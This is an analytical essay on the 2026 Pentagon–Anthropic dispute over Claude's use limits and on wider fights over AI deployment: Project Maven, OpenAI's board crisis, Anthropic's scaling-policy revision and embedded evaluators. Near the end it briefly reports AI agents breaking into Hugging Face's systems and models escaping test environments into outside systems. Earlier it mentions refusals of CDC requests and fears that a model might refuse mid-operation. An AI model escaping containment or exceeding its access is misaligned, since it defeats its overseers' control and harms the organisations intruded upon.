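The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether a supplier may forbid the US military to use its product in ways the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two such limits and risked heavy losses to keep them. The two sides' private messages became public within months because Anthropic took the dispute to court, while negotiators' messages often stay secret for decades.

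### The agreement and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

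In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the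 company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff, as published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

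Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no exceptions

The Pentagon argues first that a contractor's private rule should not be able to stop an operation the law permits. Its reasoning is that the president and Congress, who determine what the military may do, are elected, and Amodei is not. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

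A limit that looks clear in a contract may be unclear in an emergency. Suppose a base under attack relies on software that picks which incoming drones to shoot down, and the software also identifies the truck that is launching them. The contract might not settle whether the software may fire on the truck's crew without asking an officer, and the base would have only seconds to decide. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. The military could hardly plan operations that depended on such a call.

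Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of an essential AI tool reserves control over its lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might restrict Claude while soldiers were depending on it, and Michael warned that the company could disable or alter it during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency.

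These incidents were weaker evidence than they first appeared. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. Anthropic also gave the court evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

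The fear about future models is harder to dismiss because Anthropic decides how to train each new version, and a tendency to refuse certain tasks might appear only in unusual conditions that testers did not think to try. Testing cannot rule this out completely, though Judge Lin pointed out that the same is true of other companies' models.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. A company that builds a model has probably seen more of its failures than any customer has. Amodei told Michael that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

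Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance concerned civil liberties as well as reliability. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, the government might lawfully hold many scattered records about each person, and a model could combine them for millions of people, which analysts would never have time to do. On this view, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes gives little protection against surveillance that the law doesn't yet address.

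The reliability objection could stop applying as models improve, so in principle the two sides could have agreed on a test that Claude had to pass before the military used it in autonomous weapons. An accuracy test would not resolve the civil-liberties objection, though, because error-free surveillance might be even more worrying.

Critics could object that Congress should fix surveillance law, rather than a company doing so by contract. Anthropic could answer that it was not stopping the government from doing anything. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Much of the dispute is about whether a limit on use is a refusal to sell one kind of service or an attempt to govern a customer's conduct after the sale. Anthropic saw it as a refusal to sell, while Hegseth called it a "veto power" over military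 operations.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction in California | Suspends the orders of 27 February and the first designation |
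| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation | Anthropic stays out of Pentagon work but can serve other agencies |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic | The first designation and the wider bans are unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon | The second designation stands |

The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Lin held that Congress meant covert attacks, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had punished it for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". His department kept negotiating with a firm it called an unacceptable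 threat. His earlier talk of using the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but that it had acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. It also argued that officials who wanted to punish criticism would not have kept negotiating after hearing it. Judge Lin thought the government had been bargaining in private while making an example of the company in public.

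The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" what the company might do to Claude.

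Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her objection seems strong, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. The majority's reading doesn't blacklist every supplier, since the Secretary must also find that removing a product is necessary for national security, but it leaves most of them dependent on his judgement.

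The majority said it did not dispute the California judgment, since the two laws define the risk differently. That difference explains how a company can be a supply-chain risk under only one of the laws, but not why the two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from largely the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's answer in its headline, which attributes the designation to the refused contract terms and not to Anthropic's speech.

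The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), observes that the government "only had to win once". If the two cases had been independent coin tosses, the government would have had a 75% chance of winning at least one. The surviving designation is narrower than the original orders. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work, but it doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude or contractors from using it elsewhere in their business.

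On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

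### Resources and alternatives

The US government has far more aggregate power than any AI company, but little of it came from the contract in dispute, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least twenty times the contract's yearly value.

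The government's strength came from being able to make Anthropic's alternative to a deal worse. Before 24 February, Anthropic would have lost one customer if the two sides failed to agree. After Hegseth's ultimatum, it could also lose much of its business with other agencies and with every firm that sells to the military. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But for the month before the injunction, a contractor that ignored the ban risked losing Pentagon work.

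Whether a threat of this size should work depends partly on the courts. Suppose Anthropic would sacrifice $2 billion to keep its limits, and the measures would cost it $4 billion if they stood. If it expected no help from the courts, it should give way. If it believed the courts had a 60% chance of blocking the measures in time, its expected loss would fall to $1.6 billion and it should hold out. Its commitment is the same in both cases, so an equally committed firm in a country without independent courts might give way.

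The Pentagon appeared to have excellent alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's announcement supported his claim. Compte and Jehiel's model predicts that firmness fails against a side that can leave, which the Pentagon did.

The government had some difficulty leaving Anthropic, however. Hegseth's order kept Claude in military use for up to six months, and he had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on it. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The government could replace Anthropic for many purposes but evidently did not consider every Anthropic model replaceable.

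### Who controlled the model

The Pentagon had installed copies of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, and Anthropic could not alter or observe them. The limits on their use were purely contractual, as Judge Lin noted, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But the Pentagon could not train a new Claude, so it depended on Anthropic for any better model.

This makes it hard for Anthropic to enforce a limit. If an officer used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably never find out. The software recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If someone told Anthropic about a violation, it could sue for breach of contract, although much of the evidence might be classified. It could also refuse to supply the next version, which would hurt the Pentagon more if rival models were further behind.

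Several stronger methods are possible. The contract could let an independent inspector with a security clearance read the risk scores and report violations to both sides. The company could require its approval for borderline uses, or train the model to refuse the forbidden tasks. Only trained refusal works without the customer's cooperation once the model is installed.

But a limit that the vendor can enforce can also stop an operation. The Pentagon objected to having to phone Anthropic for approval because the company might say no. The appeals court treated Claude's trained refusals as the manipulation that made it a supply-chain risk. An inspector who reported only afterwards would interfere least with operations, but would discover forbidden surveillance only after it had happened.

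Anthropic could hardly police its limits, but the Pentagon still fought hard to remove them, probably in part because officials and contractors usually obey contracts even when nobody is watching. A lawyer who read that Anthropic prohibited a use would advise against it, and a contractor would worry about being sued.

### Whether the Pentagon needed Anthropic to comply

Anthropic's commitment would have given the company no leverage if the Pentagon just wanted a capable model for any lawful purpose, because the Pentagon could buy one from a competitor without changing Anthropic's mind. If the Pentagon wanted Claude itself without the limits, its aim was at least partly compliance-dependent. The Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to hand over an existing model, but engineers working under compulsion are unlikely to build better ones.

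In his announcement, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", then gave the company six months to make way for a "more patriotic service". The Pentagon appears to have first sought unrestricted access, which required Anthropic's consent, and when that failed, settled for replacing the company, which it could do without that consent.

The Pentagon may also have wanted to show other vendors what would happen to them if they refused. Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic supports this. The Pentagon could have achieved this aim even if Anthropic never complied, since other companies could learn as easily from Anthropic's losses as from its surrender. The motive remains in doubt because the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim.

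### Commitment on both sides

Anthropic's commitment is unusually well documented. It refused after Hegseth had told it the penalties and before anyone knew whether a court would block them. It had also dropped most of its other restrictions, so it was not behaving like an obstinate type.

Anthropic's commitment came mostly from aspiration. The company could survive without the Pentagon, and it offered to help with the move to another supplier, which a firm desperate for the contract would have been unlikely to do. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Amodei had made a retreat harder by publicly calling for "bright red lines" on these subjects in a January essay. By late February, Anthropic would have lost some credibility as well as the limits themselves if it had conceded, so nobody can say exactly how much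 of its firmness came from protecting its credibility and how much from protecting the limits.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had a large commercial business to fall back on, but it reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government punished Anthropic for refusing one. Good alternatives therefore don't fully explain why Anthropic held out, and its commitment probably made the difference. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI knew by then how the Pentagon treated a supplier that refused. It also doesn't establish that commitment won better terms, since OpenAI may have obtained limits too.

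The Pentagon had also committed itself, and more formally than Anthropic had. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other vendors to ask for one, so the Pentagon had the advantage that Schelling attributes to a party with many negotiations under way. Hegseth then promised publicly that the department's position "will never waver".

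Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with that promise. He had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with his lawyers, sent back new wording and hoped it would work. Either Anthropic had moved towards the Pentagon's position, or the Pentagon was more flexible in private than in public, or both. Judge Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company.

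The courts' disagreement over retaliation also matters for judging how much Anthropic's commitment harmed it. If the government was punishing speech, Anthropic might have kept its limits with less harm by refusing in private. If the appeals court is right that the refusal itself prompted the designation, refusing in private would not have prevented it.

### Customers and other vendors

Customers began to react before either court had ruled. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. A reputation for firmness may impress an opponent, but it may also drive away customers who fear getting caught in the dispute. Some buyers may have admired Anthropic's stand and bought more, but the court record does not measure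 this.

The dispute may also have strengthened the Pentagon's reputation with other vendors, who now know it will carry out a threat. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. This could make suppliers accept "all lawful uses" more readily, but it could also lead some companies to avoid military work so that they have no Pentagon contracts to lose.

The government also gave vendors a reason to doubt that giving in would protect them. Cebul and colleagues studied this kind of distrust. The government told the court that, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its moral views. Judge Lin inferred that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. The government made its argument months after that date, so it cannot explain Anthropic's refusal, but other vendors may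 remember it when they face an ultimatum.

### Three meanings of "prevail"

Whether Anthropic prevailed depends on whether prevailing means keeping its position, changing what the Pentagon does, or avoiding loss.

| Meaning of "prevail" | Anthropic | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its position | Kept both limits | Kept its demand for all lawful uses |
| Changing the other side's conduct | Did not get the Pentagon to accept the limits | Got most restrictions removed in the earlier talks, but not these two |
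| Avoiding loss | Lost its Pentagon business and some other customers | Lost full use of Claude and had to replace it |

The argument that Anthropic lost is straightforward, since it has no contract, the Pentagon has not accepted its limits and a competitor has an agreement. The surviving designation also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's own estimate that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, though Anthropic had a legal reason to stress the damage.

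Those who think Anthropic won can reply that the government used some of its most powerful tools and still could not make the company drop the two limits. A court struck down the broadest measures, and officials were soon discussing Mythos with Anthropic, even though the president had promised never to deal with the company again. But those talks are better evidence that Anthropic had a valuable product than that its commitment had persuaded anyone. The court ruling protected the company from some of the consequences of refusing but did not get it the terms it wanted.

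So far, commitment has let Anthropic keep its position, at great loss to itself, but has not changed the Pentagon's. The case is closer to the failed relief talks in Angola than to Iceland's victories over Britain, because the Pentagon could partly buy elsewhere what Anthropic could withhold.

That result may not be final. The full appeals court may take up the case, and the government's appeal against the March injunction had been waiting for the Washington ruling. A reversal would reduce Anthropic's losses, but Judge Lin made clear in March that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. To change the Pentagon's conduct, Anthropic or another vendor would still have to get such a limit into a contract and find a way to check that the military obeyed it.

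## Employees, boards and competitors: control of AI deployment inside the industry

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was between a supplier and its customer. People inside AI companies also fight over how AI is used, and the companies try to influence each other. In four such disputes since 2018, the side that wanted limits was a group of employees, a nonprofit board, or a company hoping its rivals would follow its example. All of them seem to have cared about the outcome, but they differed greatly in what they could do if they didn't get their way.

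Participants and commentators have mostly explained these disputes in terms of competition, trust and politics. Bargaining theorists built their models to explain house sales, strikes and wars, so applying them to AI companies is an untested interpretation.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. The following spring, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

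On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had won their first demand but only part of their second, because Pichai said Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

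Those who resigned gave up well-paid jobs, though AI engineers could easily find others. Google had little to lose by giving way. Press reports put the contract at about $15 million, when Google's parent company took in more than $110 billion a year. Leaked emails suggested that managers hoped Maven would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year, but even that was small compared with the cost of losing engineers whom competitors wanted to hire.

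Here too, much of the weaker side's gain seems to have come from the stronger side's indifference. In a roughly comparable case in February 2019, a much smaller group of Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $479 million contract for army headsets, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused. Microsoft had more money at stake and faced fewer signatures, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

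The Pentagon found other contractors, and Maven kept growing. The employees had changed what their employer did, but part of that change was temporary.

| Date | Google's policy or military work |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Withdraws from a $10 billion Pentagon cloud competition, partly because the work might conflict with its principles |
| December 2022 | Wins a share of Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion |
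| February 2025 | Removes the pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| July 2025 | Wins a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | Supplies the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff |

The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. When Google removed it, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The pledge was never much of a binding commitment, because nothing prevented the company from changing its principles.

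Some employees still cared enough to take risks. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. They sacrificed more for their cause than most signers of the Maven letter had, but Google kept the contract. By then government work was worth far more to Google, its rivals were competing for it, and layoffs at large technology companies had given it less reason to fear resignations.

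Resigning may also have weakened later protests, because the people who cared enough about Maven to leave in 2018 were not there to object when Google dropped the pledge.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four had lost their seats.

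Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Over that weekend it offered Altman a new laboratory to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman.

The staff had an excellent alternative, because they could keep the same leader and colleagues and expect plenty of computing power. They also had money at stake. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how strongly they felt about Altman himself.

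The directors' alternative to a deal was terrible. If they held out, they would be left in charge of a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to run or improve them. The departing employees would continue their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

The directors could dismiss Altman on their own, but they could oversee a leading AI developer only if its employees stayed. The case therefore fits the idea of a compliance-dependent aim, although the directors did not describe it that way.

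The directors showed some commitment by holding out for days while the company seemed likely to collapse. But they gave no public examples of what Altman had concealed, so the staff had to weigh an unexplained accusation against a leader they knew. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples only the following year, when she said, for instance, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

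The dismissal may not have been about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner argues that a board can't oversee a company whose chief executive keeps things from it. On her account, the directors were more committed to oversight itself than to any particular safety measure.

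### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, later used formal power over the company more successfully. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and end the nonprofit's control of it. Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan.

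In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The two officials let the restructuring go ahead in October on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it owns only about 26% of the shares.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

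A plausible reason the officials did better than the directors is that they didn't need anyone's cooperation. They only had to withhold their consent, and OpenAI's employees could not get around that by changing jobs. OpenAI was also short of time, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment if OpenAI did not finish the restructuring by the end of 2025.

The officials also compromised by accepting a more conventional company without the old cap on investors' profits. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's right to remove the company's directors applied largely to its own directors.

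### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic tried to influence other companies by restricting itself first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready. It hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act.

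Competitors imitated Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union draw on the idea. But governments moved slowly, and no wider agreement emerged on the harder safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic released a third version of the policy without the promise to pause. The first of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

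The second reason was a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. The third was that no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on an argument about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, which Anthropic released in April, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

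Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause. A strict promise can therefore bias the evidence used to decide whether it applies.

### What the critics say Anthropic broke

The old policy had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. The next version broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise had always been conditional in principle, but add that Anthropic did not correct people who thought it was binding.

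Some of those people had heard it from Anthropic's own staff. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, because it was unworkable, but that the company should never have published it. He also thinks a company should be held to account for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision.

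The blogger largely agrees, and fears that the change will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund share that fear, but they came to see the revision more positively after first reacting unfavourably. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than leave in place a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also point out that it kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

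Those reports can't replace everything a pause would have done. Williams and Freund argue that stopping development would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They argue that a report would not get the same reaction if it found the risk unacceptable and the company released the model anyway. Their argument is close to Fearon's point about costly signals.

### When competitors determine the cost

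The policy bound Anthropic only weakly because the company could rewrite it. Rewriting it meant losing trust, which Anthropic evidently preferred to the risk of falling behind. But even a company that cared deeply about safety might not want to pause alone.

Suppose a company values the safety benefits of a pause at 40 if its rivals pause too and at 5 if they don't. Pausing costs it 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. Its net gain is therefore 30 if they pause, and its net loss is 45 if they don't, so a pause is worthwhile only if the chance that they will join is above 60%. If the company cared twice as much about safety, the required chance would fall to about 36%. Greater commitment makes the company more willing to risk a pause, but its rivals still decide whether the pause achieves much.

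This may explain why Anthropic gave up one limit and defended two others in the same week. It could refuse to license Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons whatever its competitors did, but pausing while they continued would not have made the world much safer.

Another possible explanation is that refusing Hegseth was a decision about the present, while the promise to pause was about the future. The blogger writes that a company taking a stand now offers more hope than one promising to take a stand later.

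Version 3.1 contains narrower promises that explicitly depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development or release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. In other situations it may still pause but has not promised to.

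A conditional promise is easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, and it could reassure a competitor that its own caution wouldn't hand Anthropic the lead. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. For such promises to work, companies need some trustworthy way to see what happens inside each other's laboratories. (Anthropic's own policy page records a small step in that direction. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports.)

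### The letter called *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government for a way to pace AI in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the letter's launch on 28 July, with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A later copy has 1,171 names.

The signatories warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of that research. They do not yet ask the government to slow anything down.

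The Maven letter made a demand that Pichai could grant by himself, and about a dozen of his employees resigned. The 2026 letter contains no threat to leave. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so most employees probably risked little by signing. The letter is therefore a weak signal of how much they would sacrifice.

Even a letter that is easy to sign can be useful if people who privately favour a slowdown don't know how many colleagues agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also said he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

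### From a pledge to a contract

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provided for independent external auditors.

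Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that the rules on access, reporting and funding are unsettled.

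OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects.

| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
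| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers only one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

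This is a real improvement on what came before. Outside researchers who investigated one of OpenAI's security incidents over the summer had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo Research may also publish an account of what it could not check, and OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

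The assessors still see far less than an employee can. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which the blogger considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni later wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

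Schelling's point about unions, that a vaguely worded pledge is easy to retreat from, may also apply to Altman's pledge. It left the details of access open, so OpenAI could offer much less and still call the assessors "embedded". The assessors had little leverage over those details because OpenAI controlled the models and could negotiate separately with each assessor.

### Why the companies made the pledges

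The employees' letter came about six weeks before the pledges, but so much else happened that summer that the timing is little evidence that the letter led to them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and got into outside organisations' systems. Researchers had also left Anthropic, warning of threats to human existence.

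Political pressure grew after the pledges and may explain why OpenAI carried out part of its promise. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named its assessors just after California sued it over 80 incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the two officials who approved the restructuring a year earlier. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

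Amodei's explanation gives employees more credit. In a second essay, which the blogger discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees have influence because they can work elsewhere, which also gave OpenAI's employees influence in 2023. The blogger suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

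The incidents and the political reaction to them probably did more than the letter to produce the pledges. The content of the pledges is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing is. The employees asked the government for an international effort to control the pace of AI research, but the companies instead agreed to let inspectors into their own buildings. Inspections are a more direct response to models that escape from tests than to research that moves too fast. Amodei had also signed the letter, so his essay may only show what he already thought.

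If that is correct, the companies should lose interest as people forget the summer of 2026. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models. If OpenAI goes ahead on those terms without a new scandal or a court order, that would suggest a more lasting motive than embarrassment.
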